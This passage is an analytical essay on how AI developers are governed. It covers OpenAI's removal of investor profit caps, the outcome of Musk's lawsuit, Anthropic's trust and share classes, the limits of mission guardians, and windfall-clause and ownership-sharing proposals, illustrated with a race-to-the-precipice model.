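OpenAI's most practical reason was that it needed money. It expected to spend $115 billion more than it earned by the end of 2029, and told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit governance. Nolan (2025) reported that being able to issue ordinary shares was seen as critical to raising the billions OpenAI needed.

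The economist Luigi Zingales replied that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". This would be convincing if every investor had that cap, but later investors apparently had much lower ones, which could well have discouraged new investment. Someone who invested at the 2024 valuation of $157 billion with a cap of five times would stop gaining once the company was worth about $785 billion. By December 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

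Mowshowitz accepts that future investors might need uncapped shares, but sees no reason to remove the caps on money already invested. One answer is that OpenAI needed the consent of Microsoft, which could block the restructuring. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and the agreement lifted a 2019 restriction on raising capital, according to Fortune. But OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft received a large contract for its consent as well as the removal of the caps.

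Altman gave a different reason in May 2025, writing that capped profits made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. If several companies share the market, none is likely to take most of the world's income. *Obsolete* counters that investors would not have fought to remove a limit they never expected to reach. But the limit can matter to investors even if they will probably never reach it. In the example with a one in ten chance of $5 trillion, removing the caps increases the average value of the other owners' claims from $100 billion to $370 billion.

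OpenAI can also argue that the nonprofit is better off with a smaller share of a bigger company. In the illustration, the nonprofit would have received $1 trillion if the company were worth $2 trillion with caps. For 26% of the shares to be worth as much, the company would have to be worth about $3.8 trillion. A company that raises more money can build more powerful models sooner, which may make the nonprofit richer but its safety mission harder to achieve.

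A better argument for removing the caps is that the nonprofit could get money sooner. Under the caps, it might have received nothing until investors had taken their full returns, perhaps after the most dangerous period had passed. Taylor wrote that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A billion dollars for safety research could be worth more to the public now than a hundred billion afterwards. But the Foundation holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so it too now gains when their price rises.

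### Musk's lawsuit

If Musk had won his lawsuit against Altman and Brockman, the court could have undone much of this. He accused the two men of misusing his donations. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the money came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. She did not decide who was right, but indicated that Musk's claim might be strong if he could show he had attached conditions to his donations.

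The trial did not settle it either. OpenAI argued that Musk's three claims concerned events too old to sue over, with cut-off dates of 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022, as The American Bazaar reported. In May 2026 the jury agreed. The verdict form covered only these time limits, so the jurors never had to consider the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). The judge accepted the verdict and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

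Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had clearly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they did it. The jury did not decide whether they had. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If that court ruled that he had sued in time, the question of whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to him would still be open.

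The verdict also leaves open whether the 2025 deal gave the nonprofit a fair price. The attorneys general, the officials best placed to challenge the price, had agreed not to object.

### A limit that its beneficiaries could renegotiate

The cap was part of an agreement that the nonprofit and its investors could change together. Investors would gain from removing the cap, and the nonprofit's directors believed they needed the investors' money. The public stood to lose the profits above the cap, but its only representatives in the decision were two state officials. The 2019 rule that only directors without a stake could vote on such conflicts was a sensible precaution, but those directors can still agree to investors' terms if they think the company can't survive without the investors.

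The promise also became harder to keep as it became more valuable. In 2019 hardly anyone expected returns to reach the cap, so it cost investors very little. Once OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the cap could have cost them a fortune, so they had a strong reason to demand its removal. This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith in 2019.

A profit cap would be firmer if lifting it required the consent of somewho gains nothing from the change. For example, OpenAI could have given an unrelated charity the right to veto any change. The restructuring offers some evidence that this would help. OpenAI originally planned to remove both the nonprofit's control and the caps. The nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general insisted on it, but they did not insist on keeping the caps, which were removed.

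OpenAI's leaders could also have raised money on public terms. Because each investor's cap was private, outsiders could not calculate how much the nonprofit was owed, so they could not tell whether 26% was a fair exchange. They also cannot tell how much the warrant adds while its formula remains secret.

Going public would make the caps even harder to restore. By 8 June 2026 OpenAI had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, giving safety and alignment work as the reason, according to Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026). Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

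OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime, it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than expected. Weak demand is a commercial reason to delay a listing, so the delay is only modest evidence that OpenAI will put safety before money. Once it lists, pension funds and ordinary savers will be able to buy shares at a price based on unlimited profits. A new cap would then require them to give up something they had paid for.

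## Trustees without a stake and control without profit

A profit cap is meant to reduce what the people in charge can gain. A company can also leave profits uncapped and give important decisions to people who have no share in them. Anthropic has built much of its governance on this idea. A trust whose members own no stake in the company elects most of its board, and the founders' controlling vote gives them no right to profits.

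### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose, but does not specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. They would probably meet it whether they delayed a powerful model for a year or released it on time after reading a reassuring risk report.

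Under the Delaware statute, owning stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they strike this balance. The judge in *Keech v Sandford* was far stricter with the child's trustee.

Only shareholders can sue directors for striking the balance badly. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case. The people an AI catastrophe would harm could not, unless they owned enough shares, because the directors owe them no duty under this part of the law. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has a nonprofit above it whose duties a state attorney general can enforce.

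The law mainly protects directors who want to be careful and does little to change how a careless board behaves. If directors hold back a model and the share price falls, shareholders can't win a lawsuit just by proving that a release would have made more money.

### The trust and the five classes of shares

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a further safeguard. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it is a "purpose trust", managed to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people, so humanity is not a beneficiary that could sue the trustees. Under the original plan, the five trustees would choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They would also receive advance notice of some important actions.

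For three years outsiders could not read the trust agreement. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described an opaque trust with secret rules. Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus and attached the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

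The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes. Two carry a claim on the company's profits and value, and the other three carry only votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
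| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trustees choose four of the seven directors. Together, the founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the other three seats and on most other questions that go to shareholders. As long as the founders agree among themselves, public shareholders cannot elect any directors.

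Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore leave the decision to investors, who may care more about profit than any of the founders do. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could presumably still cast 50.1% of the votes.

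KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. An investor would therefore need several years to take over the elected seats. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms, according to a blogger who writes as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic announced that they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, in 2026. Under this system, a trustee who wants to stay has to please the other trustees, not the founders, which is a real protection, but the founders' first choices continue to influence who serves.

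*Bilanz* reported that the Trust could block important decisions. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees a more modest role. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, and they influence the company mainly by advising it and choosing its directors. loops adds that the trustees must get advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. They could then ask the directors they elected to vote against the action, and replace any who refused.

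Anthropic's safety policy also gives the trustees direct power over releases that the company justifies by pointing to its rivals' risks. But the company has already rewritten that policy several times.

In early October 2026 the Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors: Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

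From the start, Anthropic allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Until November 2025, one of two possible routes required 75% of the relevant votes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). Later reports, from before the prospectus, put the figure at 85%. In early October, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement.

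Suppose ending the Trust required 85% of the general vote, with votes divided as in the current prospectus. Class A holders would have 49.9%, so investors could not end the Trust without the founders. The founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. They own some Class A shares themselves. If they held a fifth of them, they would need about 62% of the rest.

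The prospectus seems to give the founders an easier way to overrule the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can do so together with the employees, without having to persuade the investors. The employees' votes come from their Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these shares as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, employees lose the shares if they go to work for a rival.

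This arrangement protects the trustees from outside investors but not from insiders. The people who can overrule the disinterested trustees are among those who gain most from the company's success.

The employees may still be a useful check on the founders, since many already worry about the most powerful internal models. If trustees tried to stop the release of such a model, the founders might find it hard to get the employees' votes. But the employees' bosses would be asking them to remove a body that could cost them a great deal of money.

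### What the founders' share separates

Many technology founders keep control of their companies after taking them public. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Usually the founders' special shares carry both extra votes and a claim on profits, so a founder who gives away too many loses control. Anthropic's founders, however, can give away nearly all their wealth and still keep the controlling vote.

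This removes one excuse for a large fortune, because the founders can't say they need to keep the money to protect the mission. It also changes how much they stand to gain or lose from each decision. Together they own about a tenth of the company, so a risky release that added $20 billion to its value would add about $2 billion to theirs. If they had given away 80% of their stock, they would gain only about $400 million. A precaution that cost the company $20 billion would likewise cost them about $400 million instead of $2 billion, so they would find it easier to be careful.

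Founders with a smaller stake would also find it easier to be reckless for reasons other than money. Suppose they wanted to be remembered as the first to build a superintelligence, and the attempt would lose the company $20 billion. Their share of that loss would be $2 billion if they owned a tenth of the company, but only $400 million if they owned a fiftieth. Investors have long worried about founders who control a company without bearing much of its losses. The problem is more serious in AI because the founders' ambition could endanger people who never invested.

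The separation of control from profit is also far from complete. The founders earn nothing from their control of the general vote, but they hold Class A shares as well as the Class F share, so they still have a financial interest. Rijo describes two irrevocable proxies that also let Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities, although the charities get the money from those shares.

Class F is also less like an office, in Kolodny's sense, than Class T is. Whoever serves as a trustee shares in the Trust's power until they leave, whereas the Class F power belongs to seven named people. According to the prospectus, they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If that is true, it is an impersonal reason for their power, because it would apply equally to anyone else with the same abilities. But the arrangement lets no one else compete for the role, and public shareholders can't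 take the vote away from founders whose judgment has deteriorated. The rule that ends Class F when most of the founders have gone at least prevents them from passing control to their children.

One way to apply Kolodny's second comparison is to imagine the Trust electing all seven directors instead of four. If the public would be just as safe, the founders' power over the other three seats serves no purpose that could justify it. The founders might answer that trustees sometimes make mistakes, which three directors who know the company well can correct. That is a reasonable argument for having some insiders on the board, but it is less clear why the insiders also need 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. One reason might be to keep those votes from investors, but the Trust could do that by holding them itself.

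### What the trustees depend on

Giving trustees no shares removes the most obvious source of bias, since they earn nothing extra when Anthropic releases a model. But enjoying the prestige of overseeing a famous company, or coming to like its executives, could still bias them.

They presumably also get most of their information from the company, so they could end up relying on its executives as heavily as Mrs Noble relied on Boardman.

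Expertise in AI safety would help the trustees. One of the Trust's first members was Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. By October 2026 its four members were Bernanke, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*. All four have impressive records, and Stubbs advises the US government on national security, but none made their career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

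That choice may be defensible, because the trustees' main job is to pick directors, and someone who ran a central bank through a financial crisis probably knows a lot about choosing people and resisting pressure. But a director who is told that a test result was a false alarm needs to know which questions to ask. If neither the trustees nor their directors know, they have to trust Anthropic's staff. Observers of the company have suggested that the Trust hire its own technical staff, who would own no shares and whom Anthropic could not fire.

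The promise that trustees will have no financial stake also does not cover everyone below them. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in shares, so directors who vote on a dangerous release may profit from it even if the trustees who elected them do not.

The Trust's existence has loosened another check. Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The exemption makes more sense for an ordinary company with one dominant owner, who can look after their own investment, than for a company controlled by trustees whose purpose is to be independent of management.

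In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also thought that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help to preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Character matters a great deal because the trustees have no money to lose by approving a bad decision and the public cannot vote them out.

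### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more legal protection than Anthropic's trustees have today. It governed a nonprofit, so no shareholder could vote its members out, and most of them had no stake in the business. On 17 November it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the firing, OpenAI announced he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

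Accounts differ on whether safety concerns led OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, so the episode isn't clearly a case of money overriding safety. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. Stokel-Walker points out that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, but OpenAI's new board had commissioned that review, and the directors who had lost their seats might have described the events differently. The two explanations also overlap, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't judge how dangerous the company's models are. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

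The employees who rebelled had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They may also have thought that the board had treated Altman badly, since it had explained so little. Their loyalty to Altman, their anger at the board and their financial interest all gave them reason to take his side.

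The board lost because a company needs staff as well as legal authority to operate. If the employees had left, the directors would have been left with the company's name, some computer files and a large computing bill. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Disinterested directors can survive such a revolt only if they can persuade enough staff that they are right, or if they would accept the company's collapse.

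Accepting the company's collapse might not have made anyone safer, either. If nearly all of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work for a company that no nonprofit controlled. The directors would have kept their powers but lost the technology, because the board of one company can do little about people who are free to continue their work elsewhere.

If Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's prospectus correctly, the founders and employees could overrule the trustees by vote, without threatening to resign. A vote would at least be slower and more orderly than the five days at OpenAI, and would give the trustees time to explain themselves. But it would also make overruling them seem like an ordinary business decision.

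OpenAI's nonprofit has gained some independence since its 2025 restructuring. In September 2026 Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. His appointment appears to meet California's condition that a second director serve only the nonprofit. But Altman, or someone designated in his place, still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the foundation's safety committee has to intervene if it disagrees.

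Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, still worries about the many directors who sit on both boards, and told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also thinks outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little.

### An ice cream company and its guardians

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's old board are mission guardians, people or bodies with no financial stake who can overrule investors to protect a company's purpose. An older example is the independent board that the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The board was meant to protect the brand's social mission, and Unilever could appoint only a minority of its members.

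In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Critics called this a boycott of Israel, and seven American states together sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever had no easy way to persuade or replace the members of Ben & Jerry's independent board. The following year it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream, and the independent board went to court over the sale.

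Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the arrangement was "ill-considered" because the board's members could do as they liked, no matter how much they harmed Unilever. In 2026 he and Reiter argued that mission guardians tend to backfire when nobody can remove them, but can work when investors can remove them. Fortune treats OpenAI's old nonprofit board as another example of this design.

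Part of their worry is that having no stake doesn't make people wise. Directors who lose nothing when the company loses money have no financial reason to put profit above the mission, but also none to notice when the mission could be served more cheaply. Investors who see this may refuse to invest or insist on a higher return, and those who have already invested will look for a way around the guardian, as Unilever did. An entrenched guardian can therefore anger the owner and still fail to protect the mission.

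The Ben & Jerry's case supports this argument better than the OpenAI case. The Ben & Jerry's board stayed in place, did what it thought right and still lost control of the result. Investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors, yet the directors were gone within days. Since this formal protection made little difference, it is hard to blame it for the outcome. A board that investors could remove might have consulted them first, which could have avoided the crisis or merely prevented the firing.

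AI also changes who suffers when a guardian is wrong. If the Ben & Jerry's board made a mistake, Unilever's shareholders bore the loss, and they had bought shares in a company that had accepted the arrangement. If a guardian of an AI company is too lenient, people who never agreed to anything may die. It could therefore be worth accepting some costly mistakes by guardians who are too strict.

Suppose a guardian blocks ten releases, at a cost of $5 billion each. Nine of the models were harmless, and the tenth had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Blocking all ten costs $50 billion and saves 10,000 lives on average, or $5 million a life. American regulators routinely accept higher costs to save a life. The public should want to keep this guardian, even though it was wrong nine times out of ten. The investors would have good financial reasons to remove it,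 since they would bear the cost and receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

### Whether a removable guardian has any power

Critics have complained that Anthropic's Trust is too easy to remove. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post written while the trust agreement was still secret, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. It mainly argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

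One reply is that trustees who can be removed still have some power, because removing them takes time and attracts attention. Some employees might resign in protest, customers might lose confidence, and the trustees could tell the public why they had objected. The people who want to remove them have to decide whether the disputed decision is worth all this.

Suppose that removing the trustees would cost the founders and employees $3 billion in lost value and damaged reputation. If the trustees blocked a release worth $1 billion to the founders and employees, they would probably accept the decision, but if the release were worth $10 billion, they would have a strong financial reason to remove the trustees. Trustees who can be removed can therefore prevent many ordinary lapses and still fail when the most money is at stake, as OpenAI's profit cap did.

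This reply also depends on the trustees' willingness to oppose the company. If they value good relations with it and never force a confrontation, nobody has to face the consequences of removing them. A trustee who is prepared to resign in public protest has more influence than one with the same legal powers who is not.

Fried and Reiter's critics and supporters can agree that somebody should be able to remove a bad guardian, but it matters who. Shareholders, founders and employees gain when a guardian stops getting in the way of profit, so they may remove good guardians as readily as bad ones. Courts have long been able to remove trustees who neglect their duties, and a judge has no financial stake in the outcome. A developer could let a court or a public official dismiss its guardians for incompetence or abuse, but not for costing the company money. That would answer Fried's complaint about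 people who can do whatever they want, without giving power over the guardians to the people they are supposed to restrain.

Investors might reject such terms. A court that could remove a guardian only for abuse would not have helped Unilever, because the Ben & Jerry's board was arguably doing its job. But Anthropic's offering suggests that investors will accept very little control when they expect a company to profit. They paid about $81 billion for shares that, as Lichtenberg quotes from the prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Anthropic could probably have given its trustees more protection and still sold its shares.

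### What the Trust has done so far

The Trust's most visible decisions are appointments. It chose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as directors, and Bernanke and Stubbs as trustees. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 filled the last of the Trust's four board seats, but Kreps's resignation in May left one vacant. The Trust's appointees therefore formed a majority of the board for only a few weeks in the seven months to early October.

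These appointments may have mattered a good deal. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, has experience of holding back products until tests show they are safe. Directors can also change a decision before it reaches a vote by asking questions that make executives reconsider, and outsiders would seldom hear about it.

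There is no comparable public evidence that the trustees have stopped a release or overruled Amodei. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, before the Trust had filled all its seats. The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons, or they may have objected in private and lost. Outsiders can't tell which because, as loops notes, the Trust does not have to make public filings of its own. If the trustees had to publish their advice on major safety decisions, with any dangerous details removed, people could see how often they disagreed with the company and what happened when they did.

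## Sharing the gain: windfall clauses, foundations and pledges

Anthropic's trustees own no shares, but the people they oversee own many. A developer's owners can also try to separate power from gain by giving the gain away. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have set aside part of the company for the public. How much these promises help the safety justification depends on whether anyone can enforce them and who decides where the money goes.

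### A promise made before the profits

Nick Bostrom was the first to propose that AI companies commit early to donating any extremely large profits, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. The paper *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a contract to do this might contain. It defines a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy. A developer would sign before it had any serious prospect of a windfall, and would owe nothing until it earned one. The donations could support people who had lost their jobs to AI, and spread gains that would otherwise go mainly to shareholders.

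The donations rise in brackets, like income tax, but the brackets are based on profits as a share of world economic output. In the preliminary version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a developer that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The first $268 billion of profit is exempt. The company owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. In total it must give away $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

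The expected cost of signing was low in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company had a 1% chance of such profits and would then owe the same amount every year for ever. They put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. (Discounting at exactly 10% a year gives nearer $1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.) They think the low cost would also make the promise lawful, because American courts judge directors by what they could expect at the time. For example, when Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, investors had recently valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that did not make them excessive pay when they were granted.

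But a windfall clause costs more as success becomes more likely. With a 50% chance of the same profits, O'Keefe and colleagues' figure would be about $32 billion. OpenAI's former profit cap, which also sent any surplus to a nonprofit, became harder to keep for the same reason. No frontier developer has publicly signed a windfall clause, and the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

Investors might also avoid a company that signed. The longer report on the clause calls this "a valid concern". If rivals that haven't signed can offer higher returns, the companies most willing to share could fall behind.

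A government could tax the windfall instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better. But a company can sign a clause without waiting for a legislature to act, and it can send the money abroad, which is an advantage when people in every country bear the risk. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would find ways around the clause. A developer could, for example, legally stay below a threshold by spending more of its income on computing power.

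A developer that had signed a windfall clause would owe nothing under it today. World output is roughly $120 trillion, and the clause exempts yearly profit up to 0.1% of that, or about $120 billion. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year, before costs. Its founders are already billionaires because investors pay now for profits they expect later. If investors took a windfall clause seriously, it would lower the share price a little, but founders would keep most of their early fortunes.

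### Sharing ownership instead of profits

More recent proposals would share ownership. Bostrom's 2025 plan for open global investment would let people around the world buy shares in the leading developers. In July 2026 OpenAI offered to give 5% of its shares to the US government, according to *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency УНН's summary of a *Financial Times* report. The talks also covered a fund to distribute the gains. OpenAI reportedly made the offer partly to win the Trump administration's support.

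Shares have value long before there is a windfall, but a fixed percentage pays less than a windfall clause if profits become enormous. The table compares the two in O'Keefe and colleagues' economy of 2060, assuming that a 5% owner receives 5% of the profits and ignoring tax.

| Company's yearly profit | Donation under the clause | 5% of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $10 billion |
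| $1 trillion | $7 billion | $50 billion |
| $5 trillion | $488 billion | $250 billion |
| $50 trillion | $16.4 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

Under the clause, a company gives away more once its profits pass about $3.4 trillion. A company could combine the two approaches by setting aside some shares now and adding more as it grows, which is roughly what Anthropic announced in October 2026.

### Why sharing could make a race safer

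Competitors may take fewer risks to win a race if losing would be less bad for them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple model to show how this could work for AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

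Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose μ and enmity are both 1, and two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.8 without knowing their own ability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, and the extra chance is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team benefits from the cut. Both teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain no longer exceeds the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%.

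Now suppose enmity is only 0.5. An extra chance of winning is worth half as much, because a rival's success is no longer so bad. Even from complete safety, a cut of 0.01 would gain a team only 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is no more than it would cost. Neither team cuts its precautions, and the chance of disaster is zero. With n teams, the general result is:

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

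More teams therefore make the race more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 no longer prevents disaster, and the chance of one is 60%.

The teams' ignorance matters a great deal here. Armstrong and colleagues find that if everyone knows everyone's ability, the leading team takes more risks when a rival is close behind. With two teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 then reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, rather than to zero. Frontier developers can test one another's public models, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide. The percentages come from a very simple model, so they are more useful for showing the direction of an effect than for predicting its size.

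Sharing profits would lower enmity if teams mainly feared missing out on money, but it would help less if they feared a rival's power. For example, Brockman and Sutskever worried in 2017 about an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, and a promise from DeepMind to donate half its profits would have done little to reassure them.

### When the winner directs the gifts

The pseudonymous blogger Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, thinks the clause could even make the race worse. In an ordinary company, a founder who is chief executive might own 10% of the shares, and a hired chief executive much less. Most of the profits belong to other investors, including anyone with a pension in an index fund. In the clause's top bracket, half of any further profit would go to good causes, and Larks expects the company's managers to choose them. The managers couldn't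 spend the money on personal luxuries, but very rich people often want political influence more, and for them, controlling a vast charitable budget is about as good as owning it.

If the winner of the race directs the gifts made under a windfall clause, it would gain more influence than without the clause, and the losers would have to watch a competitor spend trillions of dollars on causes they might detest. In the race model this would raise enmity, which is the share of the value of winning that a chief executive loses if a rival succeeds instead. Suppose a chief executive values winning at 100, a rival's success at 30 and a disaster at 0, so enmity is 0.7. A clause that takes 10 from the winner and gives it to recipients the loser cares about would change the first two values to 90 and 40, and enmity would fall to about 0.56. If the winner directs the gifts, the values might instead be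 120 and 24, and enmity would rise to 0.8.

| Arrangement | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's ability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.7 | 29% | 54% |
| Sharing with recipients both sides care about | 0.56 | 10% | 45% |
| Sharing that the winner directs | 0.8 | 38% | 59% |

These values are invented, but they show that the same donation could push the risk in either direction depending on who controls it.

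In the comments on Larks's post, Ben West objected that under the original proposals, the windfall would go into a trust that the developer does not control. Larks replied that the post was about how companies would probably carry out the idea. In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had both promised something like a windfall clause and set up a legally binding trust for it, and expected managers to have a lot of influence over any such trust. Another reader asked whether board oversight would help. Larks doubted it because many technology founders control their boards or fill them with friends.

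O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable and legitimate. They also want developers to feel comfortable signing, which is sensible because the clause needs signatories. But developers will feel most comfortable with a distributor they expect to agree with, so this aim could restore the developers' influence that the other aims are meant to limit.

Larks would prefer every company to name the same recipients in advance. The candidates include the US government, the United Nations and, through equal cash payments, everyone on Earth, but Larks finds drawbacks in all of them. Equal payments would be hard to deliver to 8 billion people, but they are the closest of these options to an impersonal use of the money because they would give no extra weight to anyone's favourite project.

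### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

The three largest promises now in force differ in how firmly they bind anyone.

| | Anthropic founders' pledge | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | About $112 billion at the offer price | About $70 billion at the offer price | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Legally binding? | No | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to an entity it owns | Yes, the assets must serve the charity's mission |
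| When is it due? | No date | No date | No date for most of it |
| Who could enforce it? | Nobody | No outside recipient | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Who chooses the recipients? | Each founder | Anthropic | The Foundation's directors |

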